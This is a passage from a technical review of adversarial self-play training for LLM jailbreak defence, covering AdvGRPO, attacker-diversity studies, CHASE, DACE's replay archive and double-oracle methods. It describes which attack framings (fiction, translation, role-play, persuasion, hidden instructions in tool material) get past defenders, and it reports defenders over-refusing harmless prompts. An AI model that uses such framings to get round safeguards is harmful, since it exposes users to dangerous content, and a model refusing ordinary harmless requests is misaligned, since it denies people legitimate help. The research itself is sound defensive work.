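| Defender (Qwen2.5-7B) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildJailbreak innocent | XSTest innocent |
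|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 0.9% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 72.8% | 88.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 1.5% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 69.6% | 91.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |

The AdvGame figures come from Paulus and colleagues, whose tests gave different results even for the untrained model. On XSTest, for example, AdvGRPO lost four to seven percentage points compared with the untrained model in the same tests, while AdvGame lost about one, even though AdvGRPO's defenders seem to answer more innocent questions than AdvGame's. The drop on WildJailbreak's innocent prompts is much larger, at more than 26 points. The Microsoft team attributes it to training with only plain innocent requests, which gave the defender no practice with innocent requests that look harmful.

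In one training run, the attacker starts well ahead. After seven or eight alternations, the defender improves and the attacker's reward falls. The rewards then level off, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* concludes that the pair has reached an equilibrium where neither player can improve, which would be a Nash equilibrium. But as with AdvGame, level reward curves are weak evidence of one, especially when the attacker tries only variations of one kind of attack.

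### More varied wording, same strategy

AdvGRPO's attackers lost variety. In the published examples from a Qwen2.5-14B attacker, every attack begins with the same two words and sets up the same sort of fictional scene. An entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for spreading probability over many next tokens, was meant to prevent this. It applied only to the first five tokens, where an attack's strategy tends to become clear. The bonus switched on when average entropy fell below 2.0, roughly the entropy of seven equally likely tokens, and grew stronger when the attacker was doing badly.

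The team tested two maximum strengths for the entropy bonus against a fixed GPT-4.1 defender, and neither solved the problem. At 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the attack reward and the attacker's text became incoherent. At 0.1, entropy stayed moderate and the openings varied, but the attacker replaced one fictional frame with another and used the new one every time. Many different sentences can express the same strategy, so an attacker can earn a bonus for varied tokens by paraphrasing.

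*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure in a much simpler setting. Two outcomes earned the same reward, but the model could reach one of them in more ways. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the model soon produced only that outcome.

### Three runs that lost over a third of their variety

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much variety an attacker lost in three runs of a similar loop. The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B, trained with GRPO, and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model trained with DPO. The attacker is rewarded only for success, as judged by a classifier. Each run has 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

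At each checkpoint, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. An embedding model converts each attack into a vector, placing attacks with similar meanings close together. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is the average distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 0.6 means that the attacks are about 60% as far apart as they were before training.

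After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same training, the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt beat the untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

Tava stopped after 12 rounds based on interim results, which can make the confidence intervals too narrow. The attacks also became 16% to 107% longer, and longer attacks tend to be closer together even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the three ADRs to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for perhaps a fifth of the loss.

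The attackers also changed tactics. In the first three updates, requests to put the harmful content into another form, such as a translation or summary, made up 53% of successful attacks. By the last three updates, that share had fallen to 16%, while requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical had risen from 14% to 63%. But some runs concentrated on fewer tactics than others. In the first run's final update, 79% of successes came from one family of tactics. In the third run, the leading family accounted for 32% and three others for 17% to 30% each, yet ADR was about as low as in the first run. Attacks can therefore become more alike within each family even when the attacker still uses several.

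### The same attacker against a frozen defender

Because the defender was learning in all three runs, we can't tell from them whether its adaptation caused the narrowing. A week later, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reported a controlled comparison of three arms. Both models learned in the co-trained arm, as before, while the defender stayed fixed in the frozen arm. The half-rate arm was the co-trained arm with the attacker's learning rate halved. Each arm ran once, with the same random seed, for 24 attacker updates (called "iterations" in the paper).

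| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that beat the untrained defender, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that beat the untrained defender, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Training attacks that beat the current defender, iterations 21–24 | 57–65% | 51–67% | 25–35% |

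The attacker trained against a frozen defender narrowed before the co-trained attacker did, so narrowing does not require a changing defender. The co-trained attacker became slightly more varied at first, with ADR peaking at 1.14 at iteration 7, and then lost almost as much variety as the attacker facing the frozen defender. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it.

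At iteration 12 the half-rate attacker had lost almost no variety, but it was still bad at attacking. Tava therefore compared checkpoints with similar success against the untrained defender. Where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 in the co-trained arm, 0.75 in the half-rate arm and 0.68 in the frozen arm, so the half-rate attacker kept less variety than the full-rate co-trained one. Each average comes from one to four checkpoints.

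Each arm had only one seed, so the delay is much less certain than the eventual narrowing. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen attacker also made two very large early updates, which may have made it narrow sooner. Its average KL divergence from the starting model reached 2,562 at iteration 2, compared with less than 3 in most later updates.

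The three earlier runs give some idea of the natural variation between runs. Their ADRs at iteration 12 were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, and the average including the new co-trained run is 0.76. The frozen arm's 0.50 is well below all four. Even so, if runs are normally distributed, a single new run would land at least this far from the average of four others about 8% of the time by chance. Runs vary less late in training, and the final gap of 0.03 between the co-trained and frozen arms is about the size of the differences between the three earlier runs.

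### Why rewarding only success narrows attacks

Tava traces the narrowing to the step between the judge's score and the attacker's next update. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks in general were. In the new arms, over iterations 2 to 12, an attack that resembled a previous success was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a previous failure. The gap was about the same whether or not the defender was learning. Rewarding only success makes attacks that resemble earlier successes more likely, and nothing in the reward favours variety.

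Large updates don't seem to be the main cause, because the half-rate arm narrowed even though its updates were small. Tava also ruled out the cap on how many attacks each update could use, since the selected attacks were as varied as the rest. But the evidence for the explanation is still correlational, because the study didn't change the reward or measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. No one checked the classifier's verdicts by hand either, so some of the favoured attacks may have exploited the classifier's biases instead of a weakness in the defender.

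GRPO can narrow a model's outputs even when several of them work equally well. In the shop example, suppose both tricks always succeed. The attacker uses role-play in five prompts out of ten, translation in three and something useless in the other two. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −2. Role-play gets a total push of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while translation gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

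Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, give the general formula. For two successful outputs with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) after one update is

η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where A⁺ is the advantage of a success and K is the number of outputs in the group. The more common output gains on the other, which widens the gap and makes the next gain larger. An output that becomes very rare stops appearing in the samples altogether. With the groups of 16 that Tava used, a trick with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups.

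In a toy problem with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on whichever one the model preferred at the start. When all three were equally likely at the start, sampling chance determined which one took over. These experiments had no KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives a formula which implies that, with a penalty, equally successful attacks would keep their original proportions in the best policy. Any narrowing among them would therefore come from the training process, not from the regularised best response.

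But in Tava's runs, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the others from iteration 7 onwards. The attacker's KL penalty has a weight of only 0.005. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, a success rate 10 points higher would multiply an attack's odds by e²⁰, or about 500 million, in the policy that maximises the penalised reward. Against a frozen defender, even that policy would be far narrower than the attacker Tava trained. Some of the gap in success may come from practice, since an attacker that keeps using one pattern may learn to execute it better.

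A narrow attacker is vulnerable if the defender later learns to block its most-used attack. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading probability evenly over all successful outputs gives the best worst-case result if someone may later disable a limited number of them. With five equally effective attacks and a defender that can block any two, an attacker that uses all five equally keeps 60% of its success, while an attacker that relies on one could lose all of it. A success-only reward does not encourage the attacker to spread its attacks in this way, because its updates, as in MAGIC, do not account for how the defender will respond.

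Lochab and colleagues propose penalizing a model for using correct answers unevenly. The penalty increased variety in mathematical reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Tava's studies don't test a comparable reward for attackers, though another attacker-defender loop, DACE, does reward diversity.

### Narrowing, equilibrium and cycles

An equilibrium attacker can be narrow or varied, depending on the game. In the shop's table it has to mix two tricks, but it would use only the stronger one if the defender could choose its guard after reading the prompt. An attacker in a cycle may also use mostly one trick at a time. AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed about as much against a frozen defender as against a learning one, so a developer can't tell from low variety whether two learning models have reached equilibrium or are cycling.

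A change in the most common type of attack is also weak evidence of cycling. In the frozen arm, the most common type alternated between hypothetical framing and format changes, even though the defender stayed fixed.

The frozen arm also affects how to interpret the variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained alone relied on a single tactic far more than the self-play attacker did. Tava's arms showed a similar contrast at iteration 12, but it had nearly disappeared by iteration 24. Self-RedTeam uses a different algorithm and a shared network, so its attacks may stay varied for longer, but we can't tell from a comparison at a single point in training.

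Other measurements give better evidence on whether Tava's co-trained pair was cycling or at equilibrium. Cycling requires the defender to learn to block the attack the attacker currently uses most, so attacks similar to earlier successes should lose some of their advantage after each defender update. Over iterations 2 to 12, their advantage was 14.1 points after a defender update and 12.7 points when the defender had not just changed. The confidence interval for the difference rules out a fall of more than about three points. The defender apparently did not weaken successful attacks enough to cause a cycle.

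The pair was also far from a Nash equilibrium, and nearly all of the possible gain was on the defender's side. In the last few iterations, about 85% of the co-trained attacker's prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded about 62% of the time against the current defender, compared with 52% for the rest. If the attacker had used only the common opening, its success rate would have risen from about 60% to 62%. But a defender that refused every prompt with that opening would have cut the attacker's success rate to about 8% (0.15 × 52%). Some innocent requests might begin with the same words, but a best response could do at least as well as this filter.

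### A nominal speed ratio of about 100

According to the two-timescale theorems, an attacker that learns much faster than the defender should favour defender-led points, provided the other conditions hold. Tava's settings give a rough idea of the ratio in a real loop. In each round, the attacker takes about 128 gradient steps at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, and the defender takes about 12 at 2×10⁻⁵. Multiplying steps by learning rates gives

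τ ≈ (128 × 2×10⁻⁴) / (12 × 2×10⁻⁵) ≈ 107

The half-rate arm has a ratio of about 53, and AdvGRPO's is about 1.

This figure is only a rough guide, because the theorems assume that both players follow the gradient of the same V. Here the attacker follows GRPO advantages, while the defender follows a DPO loss computed from pairs of replies. The gradient of the DPO loss shrinks as the loss falls. The co-trained defender's average loss fell from 0.616 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two. If every pair had the average loss, the weight on each pair's gradient would have shrunk 8- to 23-fold. Adaptive optimisers partly offset this by dividing each gradient by its recent size, but as a result learning rates don't translate directly into distances along the gradient of V. The models also differ, so parameter changes of the same size can have very different effects on their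 outputs.

Measuring how much each player's update changes the attack success rate would give a more meaningful comparison of their speeds. A developer could run the same attacks on the defender before and after its update, then test the attacker before and after its own update against a fixed defender.

Even a true ratio of 100 wouldn't guarantee a good defender by the end of a short run. The theorems describe where training can settle, but a slow defender may need many steps to get there. In Game A, with τ = 100 and an attacker step size of 0.1, the defender would cover only about a quarter of the distance to its Stackelberg point in 144 steps, the number Tava's defender takes in 12 rounds.

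The success rates also look like an early stage of training. The attacker's success rate against the current co-trained defender was between 16% and 34% over iterations 7 to 12, and rose to between 57% and 65% over the last four iterations. The attacker was still finding or refining successful attacks faster than the defender could block them. If the attacker had already reached its best reply, further training should mostly have shown the defender slowly reducing harm.

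In AdvGRPO, where the nominal ratio is about 1, the defender got ahead of the attacker. The two loops differ in too many ways to attribute this result to the ratio, but it fits a simple short-run pattern in which the faster learner gets ahead. A developer who speeds up the attacker to reach a defender-led point therefore also has to train long enough for the defender to catch up.

### Was the defender undertrained?

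Tava warns that about 12 steps per update may be too few, and that stronger defender training could change the results. Late in training, attacks succeeded about as often against the co-trained defender as against the frozen one, which supports this concern.

The defender did learn something. At iteration 24, the co-trained attacker beat the untrained defender 84% of the time, much more often than it beat the defender it was training with. The attacker from the frozen-defender arm beat the same untrained defender only 67% of the time. Co-training may have improved both the defender's resistance and the attacker's strength, and these gains may have cancelled out in the training success rate. However, the 84% was measured on a different set of harmful goals, and each arm has only one seed.

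From the eighth round on, the defender passed a test on all of the last 20 training pairs in every update. It passes on a pair if it favours the better reply over the worse one by more than the original model does. It can do this and still usually write something harmful when answering the prompt itself. The test also uses pairs from the defender's own training data, so it doesn't measure whether the defender resists new attacks.

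AdvGRPO's defender becomes much safer in about as many steps as Tava's, at a tenth of the learning rate. But it learns from its own sampled replies, while Tava's defender learns from at most 96 pairs per round. Only 64 of these pairs come from attacks, although the attacker writes about 3,000 attacks per round. Tava's defender may therefore have needed more examples, or a different training method, as much as more steps.

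A conflict between safety and usefulness is a less likely explanation, because the defenders seem to have had room to become more cautious. Whenever Tava checked them, they refused at most one more of 56 innocent prompts than the original model did. Training the final defender for much longer against the frozen final attacker would show whether it could have learned to block these attacks. If the attack success rate fell quickly, the high rate at iteration 24 would mostly reflect too little defender training. If it stayed near 60%, the DPO training or the limits of the small defender model would be more likely causes.

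## CHASE and DACE: shrinking gains and forgotten defences

Tava's attacker was still gaining ground when training ended. In other runs, the changes shrink from one round to the next. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as convergence after three attacker-defender cycles. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that ordinary loops settle into a "shallow equilibrium", where the attacker repeats itself and the defender loses its resistance to old attacks.

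### Three cycles of CHASE

CHASE pairs a 14-billion-parameter attacker with a Llama 3.1 defender. In each cycle, the attacker trains with GRPO against the frozen defender, without seeing any example jailbreaks. Its reward multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for how well the reply fulfils the original request, so an attack that drifts to a harmless topic gets a low reward. The defender then trains on the attacks that worked, first with GRPO and then by imitating a mix of good refusals and ordinary helpful replies.

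The team tested each defender on five attack methods absent from its training, using 100 harmful requests each from BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. PAP uses persuasion techniques, and the translation attack puts requests into languages such as Zulu. The StrongREJECT score in the table is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a convincing, specific harmful answer.

| Attack | Requests | Untrained | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
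|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.451 | 0.305 | 0.218 |
| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.278 |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.151 | 0.099 |
| TAP | JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.229 | 0.112 | 0.073 |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.128 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| PAP | BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.241 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
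| PAP | JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.298 | 0.159 | 0.103 |
| Translation | BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| Mean | Both | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The mean score was 43.2% lower than the untrained model's after one cycle, 66.1% lower after two and 76.0% lower after three. The second cycle added 23 percentage points to the reduction and the third added 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues call this pattern "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game".

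CHASE's own attacker got more non-refusals in each cycle, but those replies became much less harmful. Each cell gives the BeaverTails result, then the JailbreakBench result, with convincingness and specificity scored from 1 to 5.

| Cycle | Replies that didn't refuse | Convincingness | Specificity | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52%, 50% | 4.83, 4.74 | 4.66, 4.54 | 0.487, 0.455 |
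| 2 | 69%, 55% | 2.17, 3.49 | 1.77, 3.04 | 0.167, 0.311 |
| 3 | 82%, 70% | 1.80, 2.95 | 1.45, 2.55 | 0.128, 0.306 |

The team's explanation is that a stronger defender makes it hard for the attacker to avoid a refusal and still get what the original request asked for.

### Why gains can shrink without convergence

The gains shrink partly because the score can't fall below zero, so each cycle leaves less to remove. The three cycles removed 43%, 40% and 29% of the remaining score. If the third had matched the second's 40%, it would still have removed only about 14 points, so having less harm left to remove accounts for roughly nine of the 13 points of slowdown.

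Some tests were also nearly saturated. By the third cycle, the defender refused 94% of AutoDAN attacks on JailbreakBench. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because gains also shrank on PAIR, where there was still plenty of harm left to reduce.

A weakening attacker would have a similar effect, since it gives the defender less to learn from. When Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against, its average success rate fell from 43.9% at step 150 to 14.3% at step 300, well below the untrained attacker's 33.5%. CHASE's attacker may have weakened too, or it may have faced a better defender. Testing the first cycle's attacker against the third cycle's defender would help separate these explanations.

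Training in each CHASE cycle was also short. The attacker made one pass through 1,000 requests, and the defender's GRPO stage made two passes through about 1,600 prompts. In the first cycle, the defender's sampled replies to a prompt usually either all refused or all complied, which left little for GRPO to learn from. Each player may therefore have stopped well short of a best response before the other's turn.

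The defender may also have been learning to refuse too much. After one cycle, it answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but only 44% of XSTest's harmless questions and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report these figures for later cycles. If the defender was moving towards refusing every fictional request, that could produce the same shrinking gains.

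*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful control from a related setting, where the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while using its tools. When the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and then drifted to zero over the next six. When both sides adapted, it fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. Gains can therefore shrink quickly even without a second learner to reach equilibrium with.

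An attacker and defender that are cycling can still show shrinking gains for a while. In V = xy with small steps, the defender's parameter follows a sine wave. Over the quarter-cycle before a turning point, three equal intervals would bring improvements of 0.50, 0.37 and 0.13 times the wave's amplitude against one fixed attack, and the next interval would bring a loss. In CHASE, most of the tested attacks became less effective together, which makes cycling less likely, but three rounds are too few to rule it out.

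In the defender table, the percentage drop in each attack's score after the first cycle differs by less than one point between the two collections. Two separate samples of 100 requests would normally vary more. This similarity is unexplained, so an independent rerun would be valuable.

### A statistic for forgetting

DACE keeps MAGIC's separate networks, GRPO updates and 15-step blocks, but adds a reward for varied attacks and a memory of old ones. Yu and colleagues measure forgetting between an earlier step t₀ and a later step t as

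F(t₀, t) = average, over attacks in H(t₀), of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

H(t₀) contains the attacks from step t₀ that succeeded against the defender at that step. Suppose three attacks extracted the shop's discount code at step 100, and the developer now tries each one many times against the defenders saved at steps 100 and 200:

| Attack | Defender at step 100 | Defender at step 200 | Change |
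|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Translation | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Poem | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Average | 50% | 60% | +10 |

F(100, 200) is 10 percentage points, so on average the defender has become more vulnerable to these attacks, even though it improved against translation.

However, F can miss a lot of forgetting. Suppose the defender had cut the three attacks' average success rate to 5% by step 150, but the rate was back to 50% by step 200. The defender would have lost everything it had learned about them, but F(100, 200) would be zero. F also leaves out attacks that failed at step 100 and began to work later. Comparing the current defender with its best earlier checkpoint on a fixed set of attacks would detect both kinds of forgetting.

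### Paying the attacker for variety

To keep attacks varied, DACE divides them into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles such as slang, role-play and hypotheticals. The attacker names a cell for each attack, and a separate classifier agreed with 94% to 96% of these labels. The coverage reward depends on how much the attack evens out the archive of successful attacks, as measured by entropy:

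coverage reward = max(0, entropy gain from this attack / largest entropy gain from any cell)

Suppose the shop's archive has six role-play attacks, three translations and one poem. Another role-play attack would make the archive less even, so it would earn 0. A translation would earn 0.19 and a poem 1. The attacker gets the full reward if the attack works and half if it fails, so it can learn to try neglected cells even when every attack in a GRPO group fails. Dividing by the largest possible gain keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows.

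In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks reached 88% of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46%. But DACE's attacks had only slightly higher entropy, equivalent to an even spread over 32 cells, compared with 29 for MAGIC. Much of the extra coverage therefore came from cells that DACE's attacker rarely used.

### Choosing which attacks to replay

The archive keeps two counts for each attack: s for results that suggest it is still dangerous and f for results that suggest it is not. Before any tries, Yu and colleagues treat every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The standard Beta-Bernoulli formula then gives

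estimated danger = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A newly successful attack enters with s = 1 and f = 0, for an estimate of 0.67. On replay, the defender writes four replies. If any reply is unsafe, s increases by 1, and if all four are safe, f increases by 1. At the start of each round, the system multiplies both counts by 0.9 to give old results less weight, since the defender has changed since then.

Each defender step uses 64 new attacks and 32 old ones. To choose the old ones, the system draws a random number from each attack's Beta distribution and takes the 32 attacks with the highest draws. An attack with one success and one failure has the same estimate, 0.5, as an attack with five of each, but the less-tested attack has a wider distribution, so it is more likely to produce a high draw and be tested again.

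The earlier system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks past failures by their latest score, with a bonus for those replayed less often. Yu and colleagues object that one lucky refusal can make a dangerous attack look harmless. In DACE, one safe result lowers a new attack's estimate only to 0.50. After another round's decay, a second safe result lowers it to 0.40, below the cut-off of 0.45, and DACE removes the attack from its archive.

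This rule concentrates practice on attacks that the defender can't reliably block. But it discards attacks soon after the defender learns to resist them. If a discarded attack starts working again, replay can't help unless the attacker rediscovers it.

### Measured forgetting and the ablations

Yu and colleagues removed parts of DACE one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The last three columns show how often 4,000 attacks archived around each step succeeded against the same run's final defender.

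| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Grid covered at step 300 | Step-100 attacks | Step-200 attacks | Step-300 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACE | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| No replay | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| No coverage reward | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| No attacker pretraining | 30.1% | 95.0% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 10.1% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks work best against the final defender, as we would expect if the defender forgets. But these figures aren't values of F, because the table doesn't give the attacks' success rates when they entered the archive. The defender may have learned to block these attacks and then forgotten how, or it may never have learned. DACE's full defender had also practised on some of these exact prompts, so memorisation could explain part of its advantage.

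Replay seems to help more when attacks are varied. Adding it to a MAGIC-style attacker lowered WildJailbreak attack success from 19.8% to 17.8%, while removing it from DACE raised the rate from 6.8% to 16.0%. Each ablation was run only once. Wang and colleagues also tested replay on Qwen2.5-7B, where PAIR succeeded 2.4% of the time with it and 5.5% without it. They didn't retest old attacks, so the benefit may have come from extra practice on hard prompts.

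DACE was also more resistant than MAGIC to attack methods it had not trained on. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate was 17.8% against DACE, compared with 25.3% against MAGIC, and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 42.8%, compared with 54.7%. The success rates of TAP and GCG were only one or two points lower against DACE. X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks still succeeded on 79.1% of goals, down from 85.4% against MAGIC.

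DACE's advantage over MAGIC on WildJailbreak depends heavily on the judge. Attack success was 6.8% for DACE and 19.8% for MAGIC under Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training reward. The rates were 25.7% and 46.7% under WildGuard, and 25.7% and 26.2% under GPT-4o. The ablations above use Qwen3Guard, so the gaps between them might also be much smaller under GPT-4o.

### When forgetting is part of a cycle

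In a cycle, an old attack starts working again, so the attacker returns to it, and the defender relearns the old defence but loses another. To detect this, a developer would need to track both which attacks the attacker uses and how well old ones work. A return to an old attack doesn't by itself establish a cycle, as Tava's frozen-defender run showed.

Forgetting can also happen without a cycle. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained image classifiers against one type of attack and then fine-tuned them on another. Fine-tuning on only the new type made the classifiers less resistant to the old one. The researchers had fixed the order of attacks in advance, so no attacker was responding to the lost resistance.

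DACE's run without replay could fit either pattern, because Yu and colleagues don't report whether its attacker returned to the old attacks. A narrow attacker might be unable to return to them, since GRPO reinforces only prompts that the attacker still samples. The attacker and defender could then stop changing even though the old attacks would succeed. This would be a stall rather than an equilibrium, and it is probably the most useful meaning of "shallow equilibrium".

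The full DACE run shows little sign of a cycle. In its cross-play table, later defenders did better against every saved attacker, and later attackers did better against every saved defender. But the final pair was probably not at a Nash equilibrium. On 600 harmful requests, an untrained attacker beat DACE's final defender 10.3% of the time, while DACE's final attacker beat it 5.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues take the low rate as a sign of a strong defender, but, as with MAGIC, an attacker at equilibrium shouldn't do worse than an untrained one. The comparison is imperfect because DACE also rewards its attacker for coverage, and GPT-4o judged this test instead of Qwen3Guard.

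### How replay changes the game

With replay, the defender no longer minimises harm from the current attacker alone. If replay always chose the archived attack that currently works best, and gave it a third of the weight as DACE's batch sizes suggest, the defender would minimise

(2/3) · V(x, y) + (1/3) · max over archived attacks a of V(x, a)

The added term is the minimax objective, limited to attacks in the archive. Suppose the shop has archived both role-play and translation. If the attacker uses role-play between 25% and 75% of the time, the defender's best choice is then its minimax policy, which is to guard against role-play 20% of the time. With small steps, replay damps the cycle from the shop's original game, and the defender settles at 20%.

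At that point both tricks work equally well, so the attacker gains nothing by changing its mix, which can stop anywhere between 25% and 75%. The pair may therefore miss the original Nash equilibrium even though the defender has reached the policy the developer wants.

Replaying old attacks at random would not have this effect. The defender would train partly against a delayed average of past attackers, which, like AdvGame's averaged copies, wouldn't stop the cycling. DACE's method falls between random replay and always choosing the most dangerous attack, because it favours attacks that still work.

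The coverage reward also means that the players' rewards no longer sum to zero, because the attacker can get more reward for trying a neglected cell than for repeating its most harmful attack. This may still help the defender, since replay can protect only against attacks in the archive. If the attacker stopped asking for translations before any had succeeded, the archive would contain no such requests, and nothing in training would make the shop's assistant keep defending against them.

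## GPT-Red and the Red-teaming Game: training against many opponents

Yu and colleagues replay old attacks so that DACE's defender keeps practising against them. These prompts stay the same even after the defender learns to block them, but a saved attacker model can write new ones. A developer could therefore save models during training and train each new model against many of the old ones. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied a formal version of this idea to small language models. OpenAI used a looser version at a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker it announced in July 2026.

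### A game among saved models

The formal version is the double-oracle method, where an "oracle" is any procedure that returns a best response. The developer keeps one pool of attackers and one pool of defenders, and repeats four steps:

1. Test every saved attacker against every saved defender and put the results in a table.
2. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each saved model.
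3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn with theirs.
4. Add the new models to the pools.

The method stops when neither new model improves on the current solution. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version called policy-space response oracles, which uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses in step 3. This makes the method usable in games where nobody can compute an exact best response.

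Suppose the shop's attacker has a third trick, which is to ask for a poem about the discount code. The leak rates for poems are invented, like the others:

| | Role-play | Translation | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender guards against role-play | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Defender guards against translation | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The pools start with one attacker, which uses role-play, and one defender, which guards against it. With exact best responses, the method takes three rounds:

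| Round | Saved attackers | Saved defenders | Leak rate at the pool's equilibrium | Best new attacker | Best new defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | Role-play guard | 10% | Poem (100%) | None better |
| 2 | Role-play, poem | Role-play guard | 100% | None better | Translation guard (50%) |
| 3 | Role-play, poem | Both guards | 55% | None better | None better |

In the final solution, the defender guards against role-play in one in ten conversations, and the attacker uses role-play and poems equally often. Role-play succeeds with probability 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 55%, and poems with probability 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%. Translation would succeed only 45% of the time, so the attacker has no reason to add it. The method has found the equilibrium of the whole game without saving a translation attacker.

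The developer has to release the mix of defenders, rather than the newest one alone. The defender added in round 2 always guards against translation attacks, so on its own it leaks the code in 60% of role-play attacks.

### When the pool's equilibrium is not the game's

Zhang and Sandholm (2024) explain in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* why the method must eventually stop at an equilibrium if the game has finitely many policies and every best response is exact. Each round either adds a new policy to a pool or shows that no policy outside the pools would do better, and only finitely many policies can be added.

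They also prove that this can take exponentially many rounds. In one of their games, each player picks a number, and the higher number wins one point from the other player, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. Suppose both pools contain only the number 0. The best response is 1, so both players add it to their pools. The equilibrium is then for both to play 1, the best response to that is 2, and so on. If a player sets the number through 20 yes-or-no choices, reaching the highest number takes about a million rounds. Until then, the two pools tie at equilibrium, but a new opponent could beat either one by two points, the largest possible margin.

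In practice the method tends to be much faster. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play in games far too large to enumerate, using reinforcement learning instead of exact best responses.

Approximate best responses also weaken the guarantee. Suppose training in the shop's first round finds the translation trick but misses the poem. The defender responds with the translation guard, and the pools then contain the original two-trick game. Its equilibrium has a leak rate of 50%, with the defender guarding against role-play 20% of the time. If further training doesn't find the poem, the method stops. No saved model can do better, so the pool's exploitability is zero. But an attacker who asks for a poem gets the code 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of the time.

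The choice of opponents in step 3 also matters. Lanctot and colleagues show that several familiar training schemes differ only in the probabilities they give to saved opponents. Iterated best response trains against only the newest opponent, and would cycle in the shop's original table. Fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, and double oracle uses the weights from the pool's equilibrium.

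A drawback of equilibrium weights is that a new model gets no practice against saved opponents whose probability is zero. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every saved policy at least a small probability. The same problem seems to arise in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), where a language model writes programs that play games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors. The paper suggests that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program, so the next program can be very good against that opponent but brittle against the rest of the pool.

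### The Red-teaming Game

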